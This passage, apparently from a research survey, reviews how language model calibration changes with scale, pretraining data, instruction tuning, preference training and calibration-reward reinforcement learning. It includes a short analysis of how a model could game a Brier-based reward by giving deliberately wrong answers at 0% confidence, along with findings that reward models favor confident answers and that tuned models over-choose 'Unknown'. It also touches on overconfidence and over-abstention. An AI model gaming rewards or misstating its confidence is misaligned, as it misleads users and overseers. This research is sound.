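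Nakkiran and colleagues found no such trend in the sampling confidence of base models. The eight Pythia models allow a cleaner comparison because they differ in size but not in data. Zhu and colleagues found next-token ECEs below 0.1 at every size from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, with little difference between the smallest model and the largest. Size improved calibration more when the models predicted names. On MMLU, all eight models scored only slightly above chance, yet ECE fell steadily with size because the larger models were less confident. At chance accuracy, lower confidence reduces ECE even if a model can't tell which questions it can answer, so this result doesn't show that the larger models are more aware of their limits, as Zhu and colleagues think they may be.

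Much of the disagreement may come from how researchers measure confidence. Sampling confidence uses only a model's answers, so a small model that is often wrong can still be calibrated if its answers vary enough. P(True) requires the model to assess a proposed answer, and verbalized confidence requires it to state its uncertainty as a number. A small model may be bad at both even if its answer probabilities are well calibrated.

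Multiple-choice questions are hard to reconcile with this explanation, because Kadavath and colleagues found that model size affected calibration on them when confidence was measured by answer probability. But the format also requires a model to match its answer to a letter. A model may associate Washington with the first presidency and still fail to put the probability on "B", the letter beside his name. This account fits two other results from Kadavath and colleagues, who found that worked examples in the prompt improved calibration and that replacing one option with "none of the above" made it much worse, even in the 52-billion-parameter model. A direct test would apply all the confidence measures to the same questions and to models that differ only in size.

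*Also Small Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence* (2026) compared five model configurations on three datasets and found that accuracy rose with size, while how well self-evaluated confidence ranked answers hardly changed. The most accurate model was not the best at ranking on any dataset. Today's small models may already have the self-assessment skill that Kadavath and colleagues' smallest models lacked, though five configurations are too few to be sure.

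Larger models can have better-calibrated verbalized confidence simply because they are more accurate. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that median stated confidence was between 80% and 100% for every model and task. ECE fell in larger models because their accuracy rose toward this nearly fixed level, rather than because they became more cautious. The gain can disappear on harder questions. For Qwen2.5-7B, the best recalibration temperature was 0.97 on ARC, a set of school science questions, which is almost no correction, but 8.94 on TruthfulQA, which is a very large one. *BAS* (2026) compares twelve models and also found that larger and more accurate ones tended to have lower ECEs, with many exceptions. Rising accuracy combined with nearly fixed confidence could explain some of that trend too.

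### Scale and rare events

Size seems to help least with long passages of text. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) compares a model's entropy, which is its average uncertainty per token as it writes, with its log loss on human text. The two should be equal. This property differs from being right as often as one's confidence implies, but both concern whether a model's uncertainty matches its errors. In base models, entropy rises as the text gets longer, because one odd token makes the next ones harder to predict.

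Cao and colleagues measured the gap in four model families with 410 million to 72 billion parameters. They fitted a power law, in which the gap is proportional to model size raised to an exponent, so a negative exponent means the gap shrinks as models grow. On Wikipedia articles and stories, the exponent was around zero for the older families, Pythia and Llama 2, and around −0.13 for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. On programming problems, it was around −0.2 for the older families and −0.35 for the newer ones.

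Their explanation is that models go off track after producing something they saw only once in training. Suppose the $i$-th most common token has a frequency proportional to $1/i^{\alpha}$. After $m$ training tokens, the chance of producing a token seen exactly once is proportional to

$$m^{1/\alpha-1}$$

For ordinary text, $\alpha$ is close to 1, so the exponent is close to zero. More data barely helps because it keeps adding new rare items. For code, $\alpha$ is about 1.5 and the exponent is −1/3. Cutting the error tenfold would then take 1,000 times as much data, compared with 10 billion times as much at an exponent of −0.10. Kalai and colleagues' lower bound on factual errors also depends on items seen once. The fit is suggestive, but it rests on only three datasets.

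### How often a fact appears

How often a fact appears in the training text strongly affects a model's accuracy on it. The survey *Language Model Behavior* (2023) describes an experiment in which Kandpal and colleagues removed the documents relevant to certain facts before pretraining, and the model then did worse on those facts. *LMEnt* (2025) used models with known pretraining text and found that the best predictor of a right answer was the number of passages that mention the subject and the answer together, which worked better than the subject's Wikipedia page views. However, between checkpoints, a 1-billion-parameter model was more likely both to learn and to forget frequent facts than rare ones.

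Frequency can harm calibration when it raises confidence more than accuracy, as can happen when a wrong answer is more familiar than the right one. In *Popular but Wrong*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025) asked six assistants who directed a film, who performed a song or where a basketball player was born. In 40% to 70% of their errors, the assistants named a person or place that was more popular than the correct one, measured by links from Wikipedia's language editions. When the assistants were wrong about films and songs, their confidence tended to be higher if Wikipedia articles more often mentioned the answer and the subject together. The correlations ranged from 0.14 to 0.66 and were no weaker in the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 than in the 7-billion-parameter version.

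Familiarity explains only some of the overconfidence. The correlation disappeared for basketball players, who rarely appear in the same article as their birthplace. When GPT-3.5 named the wrong film director, that person was typically more obscure than the real director, with a median of 5 Wikipedia links compared with 21. Ni and colleagues tested models after post-training and used Wikipedia as a stand-in for training data they could not see, so their results don't show that pretraining caused the pattern.

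*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) separates errors that draw on a learned association with the subject from errors that don't. For the least-viewed subjects on Wikipedia, 94% of answers were errors without such an association. For the most-viewed, 52% of answers were correct, 34% were errors without an association and 14% were errors with one. So even for the most-viewed subjects, about a fifth of the answers that drew on an association were wrong.

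Models with open training data allow a more direct test, but the existing studies do not measure calibration. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) counted how often subjects and answers appear near each other in the Pile, the text used to train Pythia. The more often they did, the less a passage in the prompt influenced the 6.9-billion-parameter model, though the correlation was weak (−0.23), and an answer that is hard to change can still be wrong. *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs* (2026) traces the confidence stated by OLMo assistants to influential examples in their public training data. This can suggest the source of a stated confidence, but confirming it would require retraining the model without those examples.

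### Changing the data mixture

Few experiments change only the pretraining mixture and then measure calibration. Kadavath and colleagues came close by comparing two models of roughly equal ability that were pretrained on different data. They trained each model to predict which questions it could answer, and found that each was somewhat better at predicting its own successes than the other's. The models' confidence therefore reflected something about their own knowledge as well as the general difficulty of the question. The comparison does not show which data produces better calibration.

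*Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026) reports a controlled comparison of 1-billion-parameter models from the DataDecide project, which differ only in which kinds of text the developers left out of the training data. The models rated how much distress online posts expressed. Leaving out math and code lowered their F1 score, a measure of labeling accuracy, by 0.191, and leaving out Reddit lowered it by 0.129. Models without Reddit data relied heavily on the label "mild". Since the data mixture changed how the models used a rating scale, it could plausibly affect their stated confidence too, but the experiment did not measure confidence.

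### Why base models are hard to compare

Without such experiments, researchers can only compare finished base models, which differ in many ways at once. A small model trained on more text can match a larger one trained on less. In Wang and colleagues' tests, Olmo 3 7B had about the same accuracy on TriviaQA after 3 to 5 trillion tokens as Olmo 3 32B had after 0.55 trillion. Something besides the amount of text must also matter, because Marin 8B gained 2.5 points between 2.7 and 11.1 trillion tokens, then 7.7 points over the next 1.3 trillion. Tokenizers, which split text into tokens, can also distort comparisons. Zhu and colleagues' test of names scores only the first token, which may be a whole surname in one model and two letters in another.

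Two training runs that differ only in their random seed can produce models with different next-token probabilities. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) found that these probabilities first converge across seeds, then diverge sharply and later slowly converge again. Smaller models never reconverged, and the probabilities differed more for infrequent words, which include many of the names that factual questions ask for. A difference between two small base models may therefore be partly due to the random seed.

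Developers also rarely disclose enough to separate the causes. Cao and colleagues suspect that newer families scale better because developers now finish pretraining on cleaner, less varied text, but three of the four families they studied have no public training details.

The term "base model" has become less precise because pretraining data can include instructions. One DataDecide variant leaves out data in the style of FLAN, a collection of tasks written as instructions, so the full pretraining mixture contains such data, and a model trained on that mixture has had some instruction training before post-training begins. Comparing this model with the assistant built from it removes the differences between families, but may understate how instruction data affects calibration.

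## Before-and-after comparisons: instruction tuning and preference training

Comparing a base model with the assistant that developers built from it is the most direct way to see what post-training does. The two models share an architecture, tokenizer, pretraining text and random seed, so none of these can explain a difference in calibration. Many developers release both models, usually with "Instruct" or "IT" in the assistant's name. Researchers call the assistant instruction-tuned, although developers usually apply preference training as well as SFT.

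The first well-known comparison appeared in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI tested GPT-4 on part of MMLU before and after post-training, using the probability the model gave each letter from A to D as its confidence in that option. ECE rose from 0.007 to 0.074. The report covers the result in only a few sentences and two reliability diagrams, and does not identify which part of post-training was responsible.

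OpenAI's scoring makes the second number look small because it counts the model's confidence in all four letters, not just the one it chose. Suppose a model always puts 100% on one letter and is right 60% of the time. Its ECE is 0.40 if only the chosen letter counts. If all four count, a quarter of the confidences are 100% with 60% accuracy, and the rest are 0% although about 13% of those options are right, so the ECE is 0.20.

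### Three families before and after post-training

In 2026, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues ran a similar test on six pairs of open models from Meta's Llama 3.1, Alibaba's Qwen3 and Google's Gemma 3. They measured answer probabilities on MMLU for the base model with a plain prompt, and for the instruction-tuned model with both the same prompt and its chat template (the markers that separate the user's turns from the model's). The last column below gives each instruction-tuned model's share of wrong answers with the chat template, which is the ECE it would have if it were 100% confident in every answer.

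| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned, plain prompt | Instruction-tuned, chat template | If always 100% confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 | 0.309 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 | 0.207 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 | 0.270 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 | 0.168 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 | 0.419 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 | 0.255 |

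Calibration differs more between the families after post-training than before it. The base versions of the smaller Gemma and the smaller Llama had almost the same ECE, but the instruction-tuned Gemma's ECE is two and a half times that of the instruction-tuned Llama.

Within each family, the larger model has a lower ECE mainly because it makes fewer mistakes. With the chat template, both Llamas have a little over half the ECE of a model that is always certain. The Qwen models are at 82% and 89% of that level, and the Gemmas are within a few percent of it. So by this measure, how close a model comes to blanket certainty depends much more on its family than on its size. (This assumes that the published ECEs cover only the chosen answers. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues describe scoring all four options, but the small Gemma's Brier score of 0.416 would then be impossible at 58% accuracy.)

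On average, instruction tuning raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points and ECE by 13.1 points, from 0.062 to 0.193. The chat template raised accuracy by another 1.1 points and ECE by another 2.7, to 0.220, so it accounts for only a small part of the total increase in ECE. The paper writes these increases with percent signs, which makes them look smaller than they are, because readers may take 13.1% as a relative increase when ECE more than tripled after instruction tuning.

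*Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe, 2026) compared three pairs on MMLU and two easier sets of multiple-choice questions, ARC-Easy and CommonsenseQA. The ECE of the answer probability rose in all nine cases. On MMLU it rose from 0.044 to 0.213 for Qwen2.5-7B and from 0.012 to 0.223 for Mistral-7B, while each model's accuracy changed by no more than 0.1 points. Lower accuracy can't explain those increases, so the models' confidence must have changed. Llama 3.1 8B again had the smallest increase, from 0.005 to 0.059.

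The increase in confidence also doesn't depend on the model changing its answer. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs*, looked at questions on which Llama 3.1 8B chose the same answer before and after post-training. The two versions' predictions were similar at every layer of the network, yet the post-trained version was systematically more confident in its final output. This is one reason researchers have tried using base models to recalibrate their post-trained versions.

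Some comparisons show calibration improving. Oh and Hwang (2024), in *Does Alignment Tuning Really Break LLMs' Internal Confidence?*, found several cases where ECE fell after post-training, including Llama 3 8B on the humanities questions in MMLU. They then used static calibration error, which covers the model's confidence in every option instead of only the top one. In the cases where ECE had fallen, static calibration error rose or barely changed. It rose for every model on every task when they also read confidence from the answer letters, as OpenAI had. But when they read confidence from the least likely token in each option's text, the error fell by 1% to 6% for two models on two tasks. Their conclusion that post-training consistently harms calibration therefore holds for one combination of error measure and confidence reading.

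Oh and Hwang also ranked seven models by how much the error grew relative to its starting level, and the order was nearly the same across tasks. They attribute this to differences in the developers' post-training data and methods. Qwen2-72B ranked best on every task, which is hard to reconcile with the poor results of the newer Qwen models. It was also the largest model tested, so its size may have helped. Either way, it would be risky to assume that a new Qwen or Llama model will behave like its predecessor.

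### What models say about their confidence

Base models are already poorly calibrated when they state their confidence as a percentage, so they have less calibration to lose in post-training. In Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' tests, the stated percentages had an average ECE of 0.393 for base models and 0.608 for instruction-tuned models with the chat template. P(True) started out much better calibrated, and its ECE rose from 0.096 to 0.288.

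Proskurina and colleagues seem to contradict this, since the ECE of stated confidence fell in six of their nine comparisons, but the two teams tested confidence differently. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked each model about all four options in turn, three of which were wrong, whereas Proskurina and colleagues asked only about the option the model had chosen. A model that assigns 90% confidence to every option scores very badly on the first test but can score well on the second if the questions are easy.

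The average stated confidence of the base Llama 3.1 8B model was between 47% and 49% on each of the three datasets, and the instruction-tuned model's was between 90% and 92%.

| Dataset | Accuracy after tuning | Stated confidence after tuning | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 82.2% | 90.4% | 0.330 | 0.085 |
| CommonsenseQA | 75.9% | 91.1% | 0.240 | 0.159 |
| MMLU | 68.4% | 91.8% | 0.166 | 0.237 |

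Tuning shifted the model's confidence from one nearly constant level to another. Whether this improved calibration depended on how hard the questions were, and the improvement on ARC-Easy is not evidence that the model had learned to recognize its mistakes.

*Just Ask for Calibration* (2023), by Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, reported that models trained with human feedback were better calibrated when they stated their confidence than when researchers read it from their answer probabilities. Stated confidence can do better in such a comparison simply because post-training has made the answer probabilities less reliable, so the result is a weaker reason to ask chatbots how sure they are than many people took it to be. In Proskurina and colleagues' tests, tuning narrowed the calibration gap between the two measures in eight of nine cases, partly because answer probabilities got worse. Stated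 confidence was never better calibrated than answer probabilities, although it tied once.

### Confidence in their own answers

Instruction-tuned models are also more confident in an answer when it appears to be their own. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues gave each model a question and a candidate answer, placing the answer in either the model's own turn or the user's message, and asked how likely it was to be correct. On MMLU, placing the answer in the model's turn raised average confidence by 15.8 percentage points for P(True), 18.1 for stated percentages and 26.8 for ratings from "very low" to "very high." For GPT-5.2, the increases were 7.6, 11.2 and 22.2 points. Sycophancy would have the opposite effect, since a model trying to please the user should favor the user's answers.

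The effect suggests a simple fix, which is to present the model's answer as if the user had written it and then ask for a confidence estimate. This cut the average ECE of P(True) from 0.288 to 0.190, and that of the verbal ratings from 0.501 to 0.240, which was better than the base models' 0.340.

The prompts also differed in wording, with "your answer" in one version and "the answer" in the other, so ownership may not account for the whole effect. In addition, three-quarters of the candidate answers on MMLU were wrong, so anything that lowered confidence for every answer would have improved ECE. This second objection is weaker for open-ended questions, where the models judged a single answer and the trick still helped on average. Even there, lower ECE doesn't establish that the models became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

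### Do reward models prefer confident answers?

If people prefer confident answers, a reward model trained on their choices may learn to reward confidence. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested this by adding random confidence scores to pairs of good and bad responses. When two responses differed only in their confidence scores, the reward models gave a higher rating to the one with the higher confidence score, whether the response was good or bad. When the good response had a confidence score from 0 to 3 and the bad one had a score from 7 to 10, the reward models rated the bad response higher much more often than they did without scores.

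The reward-training formula implies that a preference like this should make a language model state higher confidence, even if the preference has nothing to do with accuracy. The training results are less clear, though. Leng and colleagues write that PPO, the standard reinforcement learning algorithm in RLHF, worsened calibration compared with the SFT model they started from. ECE usually rose slightly for Mistral-7B, but it fell in nine of twelve comparisons for Llama 3 8B. On grade-school math with step-by-step reasoning, for example, Llama's ECE dropped from 0.437 to 0.257 because its accuracy rose from 55% to 74% while it stayed almost completely confident.

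One of Leng and colleagues' control runs is a better test. In their ordinary PPO training, the prompts did not ask for a confidence, so the reward model could rarely reward a high one. For the control run, they added such a request to a quarter of the single-turn prompts and kept the same reward model. Llama's ECE on CommonsenseQA rose from 0.173 to 0.222, even though its accuracy improved by a point. When they repeated the run with a reward model they had retrained to prefer high confidence on good responses and low confidence on bad ones, ECE was 0.121. The two runs used the same prompts but different reward models, so this is fairly good evidence that a biased reward can cause overconfident statements.

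Reward models' tendency to score confident statements higher doesn't explain why answer probabilities also become overconfident, because a model that only picks a letter makes no statement about its confidence.

### Preference collapse

Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, offer an explanation for the answer probabilities. For a prompt $x$, let $y_w$ be the response that people preferred and $y_l$ the one they rejected. Preference collapse means that the model favors the winner more strongly than people do:

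$$\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi(y_w\mid x)+\pi(y_l\mid x)}>P(y_w\succ y_l\mid x)$$

The left side is the preferred response's share of the two responses' combined probability, and the right side is the share of people who prefer it. If 70% of people prefer one response and the model gives it 99% of the combined probability, the response preferred by the other 30% gets only 1%. Xiao and colleagues argue that this tendency carries over to exam questions, where the model puts nearly all its probability on one letter whether or not that letter is correct.

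The four preference-trained models that Xiao and colleagues tested had ECEs from 0.142 to 0.201. Fine-tuning them on 3,000 multiple-choice questions with known answers reduced ECE to between 0.024 and 0.065 and slightly raised accuracy. This repair is useful, but it is weak evidence about the cause, because training on labeled questions might correct overconfidence from many sources, and temperature scaling, which adds no knowledge, also reduced the ECEs to between 0.060 and 0.113. Xiao and colleagues deliberately chose badly calibrated models. They left out Meta's own instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B partly because it was decently calibrated in their tests, so their results can't support their claim that the problem is universal.

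They also ask whether a model must give up accuracy to become calibrated. They define a threshold, the highest accuracy that a model can reach with an ECE of zero. A model below the threshold is in the "calibratable" regime, where it can be perfectly calibrated without losing accuracy. Some miscalibration is unavoidable above the threshold. If the threshold were 60%, their bounds imply that some model with 55% accuracy would have an ECE of at most 0.10, twice the difference between the two accuracies. They place preference-trained models in the calibratable regime because the repair didn't make them less accurate.

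Xiao and colleagues pushed models past the threshold by training them on the text of the questions as well as the answers. The Llama-based model's accuracy rose from 62% to 83%, but its ECE was 0.090, compared with 0.024 after the lighter fine-tuning, even though the training included a penalty for miscalibration. On a dataset that was not part of the training, accuracy rose only from 78% to 80%, so most of the gain was specific to the training datasets. The threshold is hard to use because it depends on the architecture and training methods available, and Xiao and colleagues leave open how to find it for a real model. Their practical result, that developers don't have to accept this overconfidence to get a more helpful model, is more convincing than the theory.

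### Confidence without accuracy after SFT

Preference training can't be the only cause, because SFT can also make models overconfident. In *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three base models on public instruction data, without preference training, and tested them on translations of MMLU into 42 languages.

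| Model | Base ECE | After SFT on OpenHermes | After SFT on the Tulu 3 mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.051 | 0.317 | 0.185 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.041 | 0.053 | 0.066 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.023 | 0.071 | 0.073 |

The same data affected the three models very differently. On OpenHermes, Gemma's ECE rose by more than 0.26 and Mistral's by about 0.01. Because the models were trained on the same examples, the developers' own recipes can't fully explain why families diverge. Some base models may be more easily pushed into overconfidence than others. Gemma was also much smaller than the other two, and Huang and colleagues searched over several learning rates, so size or training settings could account for some of the gap.

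One of the languages was Yoruba, which did not appear in the tuning data. Fine-tuning made the models more confident in Yoruba without changing their accuracy. This kind of increase in confidence would most affect speakers of languages in which the models are already weak.

This doesn't contradict the theory that log loss favors calibration, because the theory concerns questions like those in the training data. Exam questions in Yoruba are a long way from the instruction data. The form of the training target also seems to matter. In normal SFT, the target gives the example's next token a probability of 100%. Huang and colleagues also tried label smoothing, which mixes a little of a uniform distribution into the target:

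$$\text{new target}=(1-\beta)\times\text{original target}+\frac{\beta}{K}$$

Here $K$ is the number of possible tokens and $\beta$ is the amount of smoothing. With $\beta=0.1$, the Gemma model trained on OpenHermes had an ECE of 0.044 instead of 0.317, and its accuracy fell by only 0.2 percentage points. The data were the same, so at least some of the overconfidence came from training the model towards complete certainty.

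SFT often harms calibration less than the full post-training process does. The changes for Mistral and Llama in this experiment were small. On a second multilingual test with up to ten options per question, Mistral's ECE fell from 0.150 to about 0.13 with both datasets. In the Mistral lineage that Nakkiran and colleagues tested, the large increase in ECE came with DPO.

### When tuning makes models choose "Unknown"

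Instruction tuning can also make models abstain. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave models logic questions that asked whether a conclusion was true or false given some premises, then added "Unknown" as a third option. All the questions had a definite answer, but three commercial models, including GPT-5.4-nano, chose "Unknown" 34.5% of the time, and their accuracy fell by 19.8 points. Replacing "Unknown" with an irrelevant word such as "Triangular" had a similar effect. Adding "Unknown" to ordinary four-option exam questions made little difference.

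Ling and colleagues compared base and instruction-tuned versions of Google's Gemma 4 in four sizes to test whether tuning makes models abstain more. The two smallest models chose "Unknown" more often after tuning. On one of the two datasets, they abstained roughly 0.8 to 1.5 percentage points more for each point of accuracy they gained. The 26- and 31-billion-parameter models showed little difference. Results from three versions of Olmo 3 7B suggest that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the main source of the extra abstention. Adding "Unknown" as an answer option raised its log-probability by 11.7 in the SFT version, 5.4 in the base model and only 0.6 in a version trained with reinforcement learning directly after pretraining.

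When Ling and colleagues removed the option, the commercial models got about 66% of the questions they had avoided right, compared with 50% for guessing. If a model knows a share $\alpha$ of the answers and guesses the rest, its accuracy is

$$\alpha+\frac{1-\alpha}{2}=0.66$$

which gives $\alpha=0.32$. By this estimate, the models knew about a third of the answers they had declined to give.

That may be too harsh. A model that is about two-thirds sure of every answer would also get 66% right, and declining might then be reasonable. "Unknown" is also ambiguous in this test. It could express the model's own uncertainty, but both datasets use it to mean that the premises don't settle the matter. When Ling and colleagues asked the models why they had chosen it, their explanations cited the question rather than their own ability at least 94.6% of the time. Some of the answers that look cautious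 may therefore be confident but wrong.

### What released pairs can't isolate

Comparing a released base model with its post-trained version measures the combined effect of all the post-training stages. The developer may not have released any versions from between those stages, as Xiao and colleagues point out for Llama 3.1. When the Gemma models come out worse than the Llama models, we can't tell from this comparison whether that is because Google used a different reward model, trained for longer or chose different examples.

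Intermediate versions of a model help show how each training step affects calibration, but they can't fully isolate a step's effect. If ECE jumps after DPO, the jump may depend on the earlier SFT, and DPO might do less damage to a different starting model. Researchers can find out only by training the models themselves, changing one step and keeping the others the same.

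## Training experiments: reinforcement learning and rewards for honest confidence

*Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared three kinds of reasoning training. All three started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an assistant that had already been post-trained, and used the same pool of math problems.

### One model, three training methods

In the SFT version, the model learned to reproduce step-by-step solutions written by a larger model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. Li and colleagues kept only the solutions that ended in the right answer. In the reinforcement learning version, the model wrote its own solutions and earned a reward when the final answer was right. In on-policy distillation, the model also writes its own solutions, but it learns to match the probabilities that the larger model assigns at each token.

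Li and colleagues measured confidence by how concentrated the model's next-token predictions were. For the $k$ most likely tokens at each position, they computed

$$s=-\frac{1}{k}\sum_{v\,\in\,\text{top }k}\ln p(v)$$

The score is higher when a model puts nearly all its probability on one token. That token adds little to the score, but the others are left with very little probability, so their negative logarithms are large. With $k=2$, a 50–50 split scores 0.69 and a 99–1 split scores 2.31. Because the score isn't a probability, there is no accuracy it should equal. The experiment therefore measures discrimination and can't show whether calibration changed.

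Li and colleagues used the score at three points. Before the model starts reasoning, its confidence in the first token might predict whether it will solve the problem, so a system could send hard problems to a stronger model. During reasoning, a drop in confidence might mean the solution has gone wrong, so the system could stop and save computation. After reasoning, average confidence over the whole solution might indicate which of many attempts to trust. To test this last use, they compared a majority vote over all attempts with a vote over the most confident 10%.

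| Version | AUROC before reasoning | Accuracy, vote over all attempts | Accuracy, vote over most confident 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.594 | 46.2% | 46.4% |
| SFT | 0.526 | 59.8% | 54.4% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.320 | 57.4% | 62.8% |
| On-policy distillation | 0.644 | 58.5% | 53.5% |

Before reasoning, distillation gave the best signal and reinforcement learning the worst, with an AUROC of 0.320. That is well below chance, so the model tended to be more confident on the problems it went on to fail. Li and colleagues interpret this as a weaker ability to judge difficulty. But reversing the signal would give an AUROC of 0.680, which is better than distillation's. In practice, though, nobody would know to reverse it without testing the model on problems with known answers.

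SFT gave the clearest benefit during reasoning. When Li and colleagues cut off enough low-confidence attempts to reduce the SFT model's token use to 30% of its budget, its accuracy on the AIME 2024 math competition rose from 18.8% to 26.9%. The accuracy of the model trained with reinforcement learning peaked at 25.1% with half the budget and fell to 22.9% with 30% of it.

After reasoning, filtering by confidence helped only the model trained with reinforcement learning. More than half of the average gain came from AIME 2025, which has 30 problems, so the exact size of the gain is uncertain. Filtering lowered the scores of the SFT and distilled models by about five points each. Later in the solution, the distilled model became more confident in its wrong attempts than in its right ones, whereas the reinforcement-learned model became more confident in its right attempts once it had committed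 to an approach.

The same kind of score can therefore be useful at one moment and misleading at another, depending on how the model was trained. Stopping low-confidence attempts early might work less well after an update from SFT to reinforcement learning, even if the new model is just as accurate. The study covers only math and one 7-billion-parameter starting model. SFT and distillation also used a stronger teacher, which reinforcement learning did not, so the training objective alone may not explain the differences.

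### Making confident errors expensive

None of these three methods rewarded the model for being honest about its uncertainty. Rewarding only correctness favors overconfidence, and *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports that models became more overconfident during such training.

In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Mehul Damani and colleagues at MIT changed the reward itself. Their method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), has the model give an answer and then state a confidence $c$. If $z$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

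$$R=z-(c-z)^2$$

With a correctness reward, a wrong answer earns zero regardless of the stated confidence. With RLCR, a wrong answer costs 0.36 points if the model said it was 60% sure and 0.90 if it said 95%. A right answer earns 0.84 at 60% and almost 1 at 95%. Suppose the model really has a 60% chance of being right. If it says 95%, it earns 0.24 points on average:

$$0.6\times0.9975-0.4\times0.9025\approx0.24$$

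If the model says 60%, it earns 0.36. Overstating its confidence raises the reward a little when the answer is right but lowers it much more when the answer is wrong.

One might worry that a model could game this reward by giving answers it knows are wrong and stating 0% confidence. It would certainly work if the reward were the Brier term alone, since a wrong answer at 0% has no penalty at all. Adding the correctness term removes the incentive. A model that honestly reports its chance $p$ of being right earns, on average,

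$$p-p(1-p)=p^2$$

which increases with $p$, so the model should always give the answer most likely to be right. Damani and colleagues proved that this holds for the Brier score and other suitably bounded proper scores, but not for log loss. With log loss in place of the Brier term, an honest answer with a 50% chance of being right would earn 0.5 − 0.693 = −0.193 on average. A deliberately wrong answer at 0% confidence would earn zero and so would be the better choice.

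The researchers tested the reward by training Qwen2.5-7B on questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. To create uncertainty, they removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions. They then tested the trained models on six other datasets, including trivia, math and graduate-level science.

| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | Accuracy on other datasets | ECE on other datasets |
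|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness and Brier reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The model trained on correctness alone had an ECE equal to its error rate on both sets of questions and an AUROC of 0.50, as would be expected of a model that claims to be about 100% sure of every answer. Its ECE on HotpotQA was still lower than the base model's, because it had become much more accurate while its confidence stayed near 100%. On the other datasets, its accuracy barely changed and its ECE rose. The paper's summary that ordinary reinforcement learning "hurts calibration" is therefore true of the new tasks but not, by this measure, of the training task.

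The Brier term brought the ECE on HotpotQA close to zero and lowered accuracy by about one point. Most of the improvement came from the reward, although the prompt also asked the model to analyze its uncertainty before stating a confidence. When Damani and colleagues removed that analysis from the RLCR model, its ECE rose only to 0.09. The correctness-only model still had an ECE of 0.34 when they gave it the same instructions to analyze its uncertainty.

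RLCR's advantage over simpler fixes is smaller. A separate classifier, trained to predict whether the correctness-only model was right, had an ECE of 0.07 on HotpotQA and 0.24 on the other datasets. RLCR was clearly better at telling right answers from wrong ones on the other datasets, with an AUROC of 0.68 against 0.58. But when the researchers trained on math problems instead, the classifier had the better AUROC on math, 0.78 against 0.67. The classifier also requires running a second large model, while RLCR needs only one. *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs* (2026) instead bases its training signal on a smooth approximation to AUROC, which directly targets the ranking of answers.

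Even with the Brier term, an average gap of 21 percentage points on new tasks is large. Damani and colleagues also sampled several answers to the same question and found that the model's confidences in mutually exclusive answers often added up to more than 100% on datasets it hadn't trained on. For example, it might be 70% sure of one birthplace in one sample and 60% sure of a different one in the next.

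### Why old habits persist

A reward can only reinforce what the model already does at least occasionally. If a model almost never outputs "40%," training can rarely reinforce that answer, even when the reward would favor it.

In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) sampled ten answers per math problem from Qwen3-8B, Gemma 4 E2B and OLMo 3 7B. Fewer than 5% of the answers came with a confidence below 50%, and the confidence values for wrong answers clustered at a few high numbers. Training Qwen3-8B with reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR) lowered its expected calibration error (ECE), but the model still used few distinct confidence values. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on MinervaMath than on the easier MATH-500, while its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

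Their explanation follows from how the training updates probabilities. Suppose the model chooses among several confidence values, with probability $\pi_i$ of stating value $i$. If $u_i$ is the average reward for that value and $J$ is the average reward over all values, the push towards value $i$ is

$$\pi_i\,(u_i-J)$$

Suppose a model has a 40% chance of answering a question correctly, but it states 95% confidence 99 times out of 100 and 40% only once. The average Brier reward is −0.54 for saying 95% and −0.24 for saying 40%. Although the honest value earns a much better reward, the push towards it is only about 0.003 because the model rarely states it. If the model stated both values equally often, the push would be about 0.076, or 25 times as strong. This calculation treats each question separately and omits some details of the training algorithm, but it explains why progress can be slow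 even when the reward is right.

*Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) found the same obstacle with answer probabilities. Even when researchers sampled many lines of reasoning for one question, the probability the model assigned to its final decision varied too little, so there were no well-calibrated samples for reinforcement learning to favor.

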